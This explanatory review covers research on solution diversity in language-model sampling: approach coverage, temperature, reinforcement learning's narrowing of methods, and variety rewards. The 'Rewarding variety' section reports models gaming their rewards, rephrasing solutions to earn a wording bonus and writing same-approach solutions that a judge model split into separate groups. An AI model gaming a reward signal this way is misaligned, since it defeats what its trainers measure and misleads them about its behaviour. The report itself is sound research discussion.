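It would be much cheaper to measure how different the texts are. One common measure, bigram distance, lists every pair of neighbouring words in each solution and computes

distance = 1 − (pairs found in both) / (pairs found in either)

Another common measure is the cosine distance between two solutions' embeddings, which are long lists of numbers meant to capture each solution's meaning. Cosine distance compares the directions of the two lists.

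Both measures fail on an example from Lee and colleagues with three correct solutions to one problem. Solutions A and B both use the discriminant, the quantity b² − 4ac that shows whether a quadratic equation has real roots, but they do the algebra differently. Solution C takes a different approach but shares much of its notation with B. Both measures place B closer to C than to A.

For example, the equations y = mx + b and mx − y + b = 0 describe the same line. If each symbol counts as a word, and mx as one symbol, the two equations contain nine different pairs of neighbouring words and share only one, "+ b", so their distance is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. The sentences "By calculus the minimum of y is 2" and "By symmetry the minimum of y is 2" name different methods but share five of their nine pairs, so their distance is only 0.44.

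Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on whole solutions. They generated paraphrases that kept the approach. Some changed only local wording and notation, while others also changed the whole style of presentation. Local rewording alone pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Changing the presentation as well made little further difference.

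The opposite error comes from text that most correct solutions to a problem share regardless of approach, such as restated conditions and the usual first steps. On the median problem, the average word in a correct solution appeared in about 61% of the correct solutions to that problem. The more text the solutions shared, the worse both measures were at distinguishing approaches.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B-Base had to find the length of the angle bisector CD in a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. Six correct samples all use the angle bisector theorem to divide AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four of them then use a formula for the length of a bisector, one applies Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. Two of the four put the right angle at the wrong corner, but this does no harm because they never use it. The samples differ in approach only in the last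 few lines, and even that difference is debatable, since the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem, which textbooks usually prove with the law of cosines. Depending on how strictly approaches are distinguished, the samples could count as anywhere from one approach to three.

Lee and colleagues tested five measures of this kind, including one that counts distinct equations and one that has a model break each solution into steps. All five usually gave a higher score to a set of four solutions with two approaches than to a set with only one, but they did much worse at telling three approaches from two, or four from three. So if a model's samples become more varied in wording or embeddings, that is weak evidence that the model is using more methods.

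### Sixteen correct samples, about two approaches

Approach coverage, or cov@N, is the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct samples for one problem. Lee and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem at temperature 1, kept the M correct ones, and had the judge group them. They then estimated cov@N with the same kind of counting that gives the standard estimate of pass@k. A group of n samples contributes

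1 − C(M − n, N) / C(M, N)

which is the chance that N samples picked at random from the M correct ones include at least one from that group. Adding up the contributions of all the groups gives cov@N.

Suppose that 40 samples are correct, of which 36 complete the square, three use calculus and one uses symmetry. Sixteen samples picked at random from these 40 always include completing the square. They include calculus with probability 0.80 and symmetry with probability 0.40, so cov@16 is about 2.2. If 20 samples completed the square and the other 20 used calculus, cov@16 would be 2.0. A high value therefore doesn't imply an even mixture. Two randomly chosen samples share an approach 81% of the time in the first set and 49% of the time in the second.

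Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 2.30 different approaches across 16 correct samples, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.96. So on average, about 14 of the 16 samples repeated an approach that had already appeared. Reinforcement learning lowered the number of approaches for both models.

Two models are too few to conclude that larger models use less varied methods, and the gap between these two is not large compared with the disagreement between judges. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the score was 2.30 with GPT-5.2 as judge, 2.13 with Claude Sonnet 5, and 2.03 with an open Qwen model.

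An average near two can also occur when one method dominates, as in the example where 36 of 40 samples use the same method. Wu and colleagues found that one strategy dominated GPT-4o-mini's samples on AIME problems.

### Which problems, and which samples

The choice of problems favours variety, because Lee and colleagues kept a MATH problem only if at least three distinct approaches had each worked at least once. For each problem that was neither very hard nor very short to solve, GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches and a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, tried each one eight times. About a third of the MATH training problems passed this filter, compared with 0.7% of the grade-school questions in GSM8K and 49% of the harder problems in OlympiadBench. An average over all of MATH would probably be lower than 2.30 and 1.96, while harder problems may allow more methods.

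Measuring approach coverage also required enough correct samples, so the measurement was limited to 150 problems on which the 3-billion-parameter model and every further-trained version of it produced at least 16 correct samples out of 64. The original model therefore solved each of these problems in at least a quarter of its samples. At a success rate of one quarter, 16 plain samples include a correct one 99% of the time. More sampling can gain almost nothing on such problems, whereas the argument about repeated sampling mostly concerns problems that a model rarely solves.

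The cov@N metric also ignores failed samples. It would be exactly 1 both for Model A, which uses a single approach, and for Model B, which tries nine additional approaches that never work.

In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 47% of the wrong answers from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. Each model had attempted 500 MATH problems 24 times. The wrong answers are clearly not random, but we can infer little from this about how many methods the models used. Two methods can give the same wrong answer when both start from the same misreading of the question, and a slip can occur at any step, so one method can give many different wrong answers.

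A coarser measurement can include failed samples. In *SetPO* (2026), a model rates the variety of strategies among 16 attempts at an AIME problem on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means at least 13 attempts follow the same path. The rating doesn't give the number of approaches or how often a particular approach fails.

Both Qwen2.5 models are also small and old. The nearest comparable figure for a larger model comes from a different task, turning word problems into optimisation programs. In *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found an average of 1.94 distinct types of decision variable among DeepSeek-V3's correct answers from 16 attempts per problem.

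### Cube towers and the line between strategies

*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies much stronger models using 80 problems from the AMC and AIME, two American school competitions. For each problem, the researchers collected the solutions people posted on the Art of Problem Solving website and grouped them by their decisive step. This gave 217 human strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem.

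One of the problems is about a child who has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube out. The question is how many different towers are possible. Art of Problem Solving's *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17* gives two written solutions, and GPT-5.4 produced a third calculation:

- Bijection (a one-to-one matching): put the leftover cube on top. Every tower of eight then becomes exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and removing the top cube reverses this. There are 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260 such arrangements.
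- Casework: the leftover cube is red, blue or green. These cases give 8!/(1!·3!·4!) = 280, 8!/(2!·2!·4!) = 420 and 8!/(2!·3!·3!) = 560 towers, which add up to 1,260.
- Inclusion–exclusion: ignore the supply of cubes, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 colourings. Subtract those with too many red (3,489), too many blue (1,697) or too many green (577), then add back the ones subtracted twice (406 and 56). The result is again 1,260.

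Yang and colleagues count two strategies here, the bijection and casework. They put GPT-5.4's inclusion–exclusion under casework because, in their notes for this problem, they treat counting the unwanted cases as a version of counting the wanted ones. That is defensible, since both calculations divide the towers by which colour runs short or over. But Lee and colleagues include the choice of mathematical tools in their definition, so someone using it could reasonably call inclusion–exclusion a third approach. The counts in the two studies are therefore not quite comparable.

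### What four frontier models could list

Yang and colleagues gave each problem once to each of four models and asked for multiple distinct strategies. Two models, one of them GPT-5.4 itself, then compared every strategy with the human ones. Those two models disagreed on 184 of the 924 cases, and people settled these.

| Model | Human strategies found, out of 217 | Valid strategies missing from the human set | Valid strategies per problem |
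|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (69%) | 34 | 2.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 130 (60%) | 21 | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128 (59%) | 24 | 1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 (46%) | 10 | 1.38 |
| All four together | 175 (81%) | 50 | 2.81 |

No single model matched the human set, but together the four models produced 225 distinct valid strategies, slightly more than the 217 that people had posted. They found 36 of the 37 human strategies in algebra but only 38 of the 53 in geometry. Combinatorics and probability accounted for 36 of the 50 strategies they added to the human set.

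One of those additions is for a problem in which someone starts at 0 and moves one step up or down after each of eight coin tosses. The task is to find the probability that they reach 4 at some point. The posted solutions count the successful sequences by cases or in blocks. Gemini used the reflection principle. If a sequence reaches 4 but ends below it, swapping heads and tails in every toss after the first arrival at 4 gives a sequence that ends as far above 4 as the original ended below. Nine sequences end above 4, so nine must also reach 4 and end below it. Another 28 end exactly at 4, for a total of 46 out of 256. Probability textbooks teach this method, so it is new only in that the posted solutions didn't include it.

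The human set pools the work of many people, so a single strong contestant might list fewer strategies than Gemini did. The models may also have seen these problems and their posted solutions in training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, which would make the human strategies easier to reproduce. The models ran mostly on their providers' default settings, with different length limits, so the ranking in the table is only weak evidence of how they compare.

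The prompt matters more than any of this for repeated sampling. A model that lists several strategies in one answer can avoid repeating earlier ones because they are in its context, but separate samples are generated without access to each other. The study therefore measures which methods a model can produce on request. A model that can produce three methods could still use the same one in nearly every sample when the prompt doesn't ask for different methods. In the coding experiments of Jangra and Muresan, asking Gemma for a fundamentally different algorithm more than doubled how often a set of ten programs included both reference types.

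Knowing more methods could hardly have raised coverage here, because the models answered between 95% and 100% of the problems correctly when Yang and colleagues asked for only one solution. Asking for several lowered the number of problems on which Claude had at least one correct answer from 76 to 69. The other three models' counts changed by at most two.

A single request may not exhaust a model's repertoire, so Yang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure twice on 20 of the problems.

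| Model | Distinct strategies after one run | After two runs | After three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 52 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 42 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 30 | 33 |
| Sum | 144 | 167 | 177 |

The bottom row is the sum of the four models' separate tallies, so a strategy that every model found counts four times, although the paper describes the row as a union of all the strategies found. The first rerun raised the sum by 16% and the second by 6%, although Claude gained slightly more from the second. After three runs, Gemini had found 39 of the 55 human strategies for these problems, only four more than after one. Only the random draw changed between runs, so these reruns are the closest the study comes to plain resampling. They suggest that repeating the same request soon stops producing new methods.

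### Few methods, but on problems the models already solve

The two studies use very different models and prompts, yet both find roughly two methods per problem. Part of the reason must be that school competition problems have a limited number of solutions. Even a large online community had posted fewer than three strategies per problem on average.

It is safe to say that most correct samples for problems like these repeat a method, regardless of exactly where the judge draws the line between methods. If GPT-5.2 had missed half the approaches, and Qwen2.5-3B's true average were 4.6 approaches instead of 2.3, more than 11 of the 16 correct samples would still be repeats, and with a thousand correct samples, nearly all would be.

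Attempts at research problems may vary more in method. When Adamczewski and Bloom first read GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of one Erdős conjecture, they found three distinct arguments. Both Qwen2.5 models averaged fewer than three in 16 correct samples, but Adamczewski and Bloom had varied the agent's set-up between attempts.

It is much harder to say whether different methods account for the problems that only repeated sampling solves. Lee and colleagues found that sets of samples spread over more approaches solved more problems, but their prompts specified the approaches. Counting methods among correct samples can't answer this for plain resampling, because a problem that a model solves once in a thousand samples has only one correct sample, and therefore only one method to count.

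## Why do samples from one model resemble each other?

Most correct samples for a problem repeat a method that has already appeared, even though every token is drawn at random. Raising the temperature makes the draws more random, but it reduces the repetition only a little.

### More randomness, few new ideas

Chen and colleagues found with Codex that the best temperature rises with the number of samples. AlphaCode's developers saw the same tendency, but the model's solve rates hardly changed over a wide range of temperatures. Even at AlphaCode's low setting of 0.25, sampling was slightly more random than the probabilities the model had learned, because training had already divided the scores by 0.2.

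Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1 for their coding experiments. Coverage improved at higher temperatures but seemed to level off. Even then, they often found that new samples changed minor details of the code but kept the same flawed idea.

The trouble is that temperature acts on every token, while the approach may depend on only a few. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model takes a rare but sound approach in 1% of samples. Writing out the solution then takes 500 tokens, and at each one the model has a 0.05% chance of a fatal slip. If there are only two options at each point, temperature has these effects:

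| Temperature | Takes the rare approach | Writes 500 tokens without a slip | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 77.9% | 0.78% |
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 60.7% | 0.92% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 0.19% |

Raising the temperature slightly above 1.0 helps a little. At 1.5, the model tries the rare approach more than four times as often as at 1.0, but it solves the problem that way only a quarter as often. If the prompt named the approach, the model would succeed 77.9% of the time at temperature 1.0.

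Real models can notice and repair some slips, so the damage may be smaller than this, but it does occur. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, did worse above temperature 1 because its output became less coherent. A version with further training was much less sensitive to temperature.

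### Base models catch up

That further training, called post-training, may make samples more alike. Wang and colleagues compared base models with their "instruct" versions, which were post-trained to follow instructions. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises, with one sample per problem, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved far fewer problems than the instruct version, but it overtook the instruct version as the number of samples grew. Two Llama 3.1 base models also caught up with or passed their instruct versions on these exercises. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, only the DeepSeek base model caught up with or passed its instruct version.

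Wang and colleagues think base models catch up with post-trained models as the number of samples grows because base models are more diverse, since post-training usually aims at a single good response. But base models can catch up for other reasons. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and post-training raises the success rate from 30% to 90% on one and lowers it from 2% to zero on the other. With one sample, post-training raises average coverage from 16% to 45%. With a hundred samples, it lowers average coverage from 93% to 50%. The base model's 2% success rate on the second problem might have come from a rare approach, or from a common approach that the model rarely executed correctly.

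Reinforcement learning probably disadvantages approaches that the model rarely takes. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. A verifier gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect answers 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. An approach that the model takes 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of eight, so training usually has no chance to reinforce it.

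A common approach can also pull ahead of a rare one that is just as good. Suppose a model takes approach A 40% of the time and approach B 4% of the time, always succeeds with either, and fails otherwise. The average reward is 0.44. If we treat the choice of approach as a single random draw, a basic form of reinforcement learning changes each approach's score in proportion to

(how often the model takes it) × (its reward − the average reward)

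This is 0.40 × 0.56 = 0.224 for A and 0.04 × 0.56 = 0.0224 for B. A's score rises ten times as fast, so the gap grows even though both always work.

### Does reinforcement learning reduce coverage?

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 samples. Coding and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, although most of the starting models in those tests had already received some post-training.

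The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In part of the coding results, a trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which its starting model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

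| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps, single-sample success on Omni-MATH had nearly tripled, while coverage with 256 samples had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems.

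These results are less uniform than the study's abstract suggests. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO at 150 steps. With 256 samples, all six slightly raised coverage on MATH500, and three slightly raised it on the Omni-MATH test problems. In these experiments, coverage clearly fell only with longer GRPO training.

Lower randomness explains only part of the loss of coverage after training. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its token choices were about as random as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so training had apparently also changed which answers were likely.

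Other kinds of post-training can raise coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples tested. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns it learned from the stronger model.

### Lucky answers, short training and the wrong target

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models too much credit for lucky answers. They count a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right, and they used an 8-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of samples up to 1,024.

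Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They looked at grade-school questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of samples. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model.

But even people can miss a lucky answer. Yue and colleagues print two base-model samples as examples of correct reasoning on AIME, but one contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The sample adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it still reaches the correct answer, 73.

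Luck is unlikely to explain the coding results, because a guessed program rarely passes a full set of tests. But the coding evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 reasoning paper by Chen and others in which reinforcement learning improved coverage with up to 1,024 samples, and the lead lasted on LiveCodeBench.

Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that rewarding correct answers promotes correct reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share c of the samples reason correctly, and the rewards have standard deviation σ, then GRPO's average training signal for a correctly reasoned sample in a large group is

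(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

This is positive, so correct reasoning becomes more common. But the result applies to correct reasoning as a whole, and a rare approach can still lose share to a common one. In the example with approaches A and B, correct reasoning becomes more common overall while A's lead over B grows. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning and narrow its range of approaches at the same time.

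Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and others (2025) suspect that earlier experiments stayed within one domain and stopped before real exploration began. They found new reasoning patterns after reinforcement learning, but also some loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues found that more training lowered coverage, but 450 steps on one kind of mathematics is a weak test of this idea.

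A model can also be trained on pass@k directly, an approach that Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, mention among earlier methods. For a problem with success rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times as much. With k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 when p is 1% and only 0.06 when p is 50%. Training on pass@8 therefore puts about 120 times more weight on improving the harder problem, which should help coverage. But on any single problem, pass@k depends only on p. This target gives no extra credit for a second approach over more success with the first, although it puts less pressure on the model to perfect its favourite approach to problems it already solves.

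### Higher coverage with fewer approaches

Coverage and variety of approach can move in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems for 100 steps with GRPO. Coverage with 32 samples on OlympiadBench rose from 60.30% to 64.44%, a gain of about 28 of its 675 problems. On a separate set of MATH problems, the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct samples fell from 2.302 to 1.786.

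In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, coverage also rose, from 66.52% to 71.70%, while the number of approaches fell from 1.956 to 1.761. The results were similar when Lee and colleagues repeated the 3-billion-parameter training with three random seeds. When Claude Sonnet 5 grouped the solutions instead of GPT-5.2, the number of approaches fell less, from 2.129 to 1.791.

A model can solve more problems with fewer approaches if it executes the approaches it uses most more reliably, or if it drops ones that rarely worked. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened. It also measured approaches only on problems that the base model solved fairly often, so the result might differ on the harder problems that account for the extra coverage.

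These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models sometimes needed hundreds of samples to overtake the trained models. When Lee and colleagues doubled the training to 200 steps, coverage with 32 samples fell to 63.70%, still above the base model's, and the number of approaches fell to 1.450.

### Rewarding variety

If ordinary reinforcement learning narrows the range of approaches a model tries, one solution is to reward variety as well as correctness. Lee and colleagues tested several such rewards on Qwen2.5-3B.

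| Training | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 32 samples | Approaches in 16 correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| Reward for varied embeddings | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.85 |
| Reward for varied wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| Reward for new equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |
| Reward for approaches counted by a judge | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 |

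Every trained model had higher coverage and fewer approaches than the base model. The embedding and equation rewards seem to have preserved slightly more approaches than GRPO, but the differences are no larger than those between training runs with different seeds.

The wording reward failed because a model can earn it by rephrasing. Suppose the average distance is 0.5 between solutions that share an approach, which make up 80% of pairs, and 0.6 between the rest. The model could raise the overall average from 0.52 to 0.6 by using a different approach in every sample or, much more easily, by rewording solutions that share an approach until they are as far apart as the rest. Lee and colleagues found that 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach. The equation reward also worked mainly by varying the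 equations within an approach.

They then tried to reward variety in approaches directly. An open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters grouped the correct solutions by approach. In the version shown in the table, each solution in a group of n earned a bonus of 1/√n. Eight correct solutions in one group would earn a total bonus of 2.8, while two groups of four would earn 4.0. The model being sampled should therefore have benefited from spreading its solutions over several approaches.

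Instead, its approaches became even less varied than under GRPO. The Qwen judge counted 18% fewer approaches than the base model produced, and GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, counted 38% fewer. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge would put in separate groups even when they used the same approach. GPT-5.2 also counted fewer approaches under two other bonus formulas than under GRPO.

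A judge can be accurate enough to measure variety and still provide poor rewards for training. If the judge consistently counted a final check of the answer as a new approach, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did with simple prompts, a model could get a bonus by adding a check to some of its solutions. Lee and colleagues tested judge rewards on only one size of model, so a better judge or a larger model might improve the results.

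*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* describes a more elaborate reward called GCPO, which credits each correct sample for what it adds to its group. In a simple case, m correct samples with unrelated embeddings have a combined value of m·ln 2, while m identical ones have a value of ln(1 + m). For four samples, these values are 2.77 and 1.61. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B trained with GCPO had an average single-sample score of 46.9%, eight points higher than with DAPO, another reinforcement learning method. This substantial gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the model used more methods, because embeddings are an unreliable guide to approaches.

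Training on worked examples may be more promising. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on answers that each solved a problem by three different approaches, and another on answers that each presented one approach in three styles. When both copies wrote three solutions per answer, the copy trained on different approaches solved 69.8% of OlympiadBench problems at least once, compared with 65.8% for the other copy. On 60 AIME problems, however, it solved 34 and the other copy solved 35. The three solutions were also part of the same answer, so the gain may not carry over to separate samples.

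### The same search in every sample

A model can also favour one solution when it can produce several. Hou and Tang (2026) studied this in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, using logic puzzles with a known set of valid solutions. In the main puzzles, five entities each take a different one of five values, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six valid assignments. They told the models that any valid solution was acceptable and sent each puzzle 32 times.

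On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent one made up 58% to 72% of a model's valid answers. If the models had chosen evenly, its share would have been about 26%. The models could still find the other solutions. When extra facts ruled out all but one, the models gave the remaining solution 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they had rarely chosen it before.

Hou and Tang could often predict the favourite by assuming that the model starts with whichever entity has the fewest options. For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each need a different room, numbered 1 to 3, and Cal can't have room 3. A search in name order first puts Ann in room 1 and Bob in room 2. That leaves only room 3 for Cal, so the search backs up and moves Bob to room 3 and Cal to room 2. A search that starts with Cal, who has the fewest options, reaches a different valid assignment, with Cal in room 1, Ann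 in room 2 and Bob in room 3.

On new puzzles where these two rules predicted different solutions, 42% to 48% of the three main models' answers matched the fewest-options rule, while 11% to 16% matched name order. Telling the models to search in a particular order increased the share of answers that matched that order's solution by 39 to 72 percentage points. This is good evidence that search order affects the answer, although the models may not actually search this way internally.

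This also helps to explain why instructing the models to choose uniformly at random had almost no effect on how widely their answers were spread over the valid solutions. Raising the temperature by 0.25 had a small effect, and a larger increase left two of the three main models with almost no valid answers. Relabelling the values and shuffling the facts for each request worked much better. On the six-solution puzzles, this increased the spread of Qwen3-1.7B's answers from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally used solutions to about 4.6, with little loss of validity.

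Different valid answers can come from the same approach. In the room example, both answers come from the same kind of search, carried out in a different order. Any valid answer solves these puzzles, so strongly favouring one doesn't reduce coverage. In mathematics or programming, however, the first idea a model favours may not work, and plain resampling will mostly return to it.

A model can develop such favourites without reinforcement learning. Hou and Tang tested Olmo 3 7B Think after three stages of training. After the earliest, in which the model learned from example answers, its most frequent solution already made up 64% of its valid answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, made no clear difference. They didn't test the base model, so the preference may predate post-training.

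Different models often have the same favourite answer. The three main models come from different developers, but any two of them had the same favourite on 63% to 81% of the main puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen at random, the two would have matched on about 30%. Switching to another developer's model may therefore produce the same answer again.

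## Do varied prompts or a second model solve more than plain resampling?

Plain resampling mostly repeats a model's most common approaches. To test whether this limits how many problems get solved, researchers can spread the same number of samples over different approaches, prompts or models. If those samples solve more problems, plain resampling was missing useful variety.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

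AlphaCode's random tags and PlanSearch both spread samples by varying the prompt, but the tags may have worked as hints, and PlanSearch gave the model far more written reasoning than the plain samples had. A fair comparison with plain resampling has to rule out such advantages.

Both methods in a comparison should use the same number of tokens, including those for listing ideas. Even then, one may need more computing resources than the other, depending on how the hardware generates the samples. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026) studies this by keeping the number of samples fixed and varying the number of generation calls and the batch size.

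A fair test of whether variety helps should compare sets of samples that are equally good on average. A clearer prompt raises coverage even if every sample uses it, so that part of a gain isn't due to variety. Hints cause a similar problem, since one like "use modular arithmetic" may give away half the solution. A good control would give the plain samples similar help, such as one fixed hint. Researchers should also choose settings, such as the number of hints, using different problems from the ones they report results on.

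### The same number of solutions, but more approaches

Lee and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled test, using 469 MATH problems for which GPT-5.2 had written several workable plans. They gave a model one plan at a time and collected solutions for each. They then assembled sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions, drawn either from one randomly chosen plan or evenly from two or four plans. Because the plans were chosen at random, the average solution was equally good whether a set used one, two or four plans. The table shows how often a set contained at least one correct solution.

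| Model | Author of the plans | 4 solutions, one approach | 4 solutions, four approaches | 16 solutions, one approach | 16 solutions, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 71.9% | 81.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 79.7% | 83.9% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 75.2% | 77.6% | 84.6% | 86.7% |

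With GPT-5.2's plans and 16 solutions, using four approaches instead of one added 4.5 to 7.7 percentage points. For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, using four approaches helped about as much as doubling the number of solutions. GPT-4o-mini reached 79.7% with four solutions from four approaches and 79.5% with eight solutions from one approach.

The direction of this result was certain in advance. Suppose a solution fails with probability f₁ under one plan and f₂ under another. Four solutions from a randomly chosen plan all fail with an average probability of (f₁⁴ + f₂⁴)/2. Two solutions from each plan all fail with probability f₁²f₂². The difference between the two is

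(f₁⁴ + f₂⁴)/2 − f₁²f₂² = (f₁² − f₂²)²/2

which is never negative. Mixing the plans therefore can't do worse on average, and it does better whenever one plan is easier for the model than the other. The useful finding is the size of the gain, which shows that a model's chances on a problem can depend a good deal on the approach it takes.

The experiment doesn't show that mixing plans beats plain resampling, because its baseline used one randomly chosen plan, whereas a model under plain resampling can use a different plan for each sample and favor one over the other. Suppose the plans' failure rates are f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = 0.9. Four solutions from one randomly chosen plan include a correct one 64.1% of the time, and two from each plan do so 79.8% of the time. Plain resampling would beat that mix, at 91.5%, if the model took the better plan in 90% of its samples, but would reach only 45.3% if it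 took the worse plan in 90%.

The plans also came from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini proposed its own approaches, the gain with 16 solutions fell from 5.3 points to 2.1. Individually, GPT-5.2's plans were no more helpful than GPT-4o-mini's own (83.9% against 84.6%). GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have helped mainly by proposing approaches that complemented each other better.

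An extra approach is useful only if the model can carry it out. Lee and colleagues tested this with their two copies of Qwen3-4B, one trained to vary its approach within an answer and the other only its style. On problems where Qwen3-4B could execute several approaches, the first copy was 11.7 points more accurate than the second. On 30 problems where several approaches worked for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini but not for Qwen3-4B, the advantage was only 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5). Thirty problems are too few for a precise comparison, but a smaller advantage makes sense when the model can't use the extra approaches.

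### Naming a theorem first

*GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared varied prompts directly with plain resampling. The model first generates one theorem or concept that might help with the problem. It then adds new concepts one at a time, with the list so far in its prompt, until it has no more to add or reaches a limit. The method divides 100 samples evenly among the concepts, with one concept in each prompt. Listing the concepts takes only a few short calls, so the method adds much less computation than PlanSearch does.

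The table shows some of the coverage results with 50 samples. HumanEval is the set of 164 Python problems on which OpenAI first tested Codex, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and CommonSenseQA contains everyday questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain resampling | GuidedSampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | MATH | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | OlympiadBench | 33.2% | 43.5% |
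| Gemma-3-27B | HumanEval | 83.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | GPQA-Diamond | 70.2% | 92.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | MATH | 71.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MATH | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CommonSenseQA | 98.9% | 95.7% |

Several of these gains are large, but some are probably overstated. Handa and colleagues chose the number of concepts that scored best on the same benchmarks used for their main results. The paper also reports the average improvement inconsistently. The abstract gives 21.6% and a later figure gives 16.01%, but the four benchmark averages listed with that figure have a mean of 12.0%.

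The biggest gain in the table, on GPQA-Diamond, is the hardest to interpret because the questions are multiple choice. If a model always picks the same wrong option, plain resampling never solves the question. If odd hints lead the model to choose the right option in 5% of samples, 50 samples have a 92% chance of including it at least once, even if the model's reasoning is no better. The gains on HumanEval and OlympiadBench are harder to explain this way.

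It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using different concepts. Handa and colleagues had a larger Qwen model name the main concept in each solution. On MATH, where the average improvement was largest (21.8%), the number of distinct concepts per problem rose only from 3.54 to 3.66. On OlympiadBench it rose from 3.25 to 3.81, but the average improvement was just 3.1%. Variety could still be the cause, because these counts don't measure how evenly the samples are spread over the concepts. The counts are also rough. One list of concepts from guided solutions to an olympiad problem includes the pigeonhole principle twice, the second time as "Dirichlet's Box Principle".

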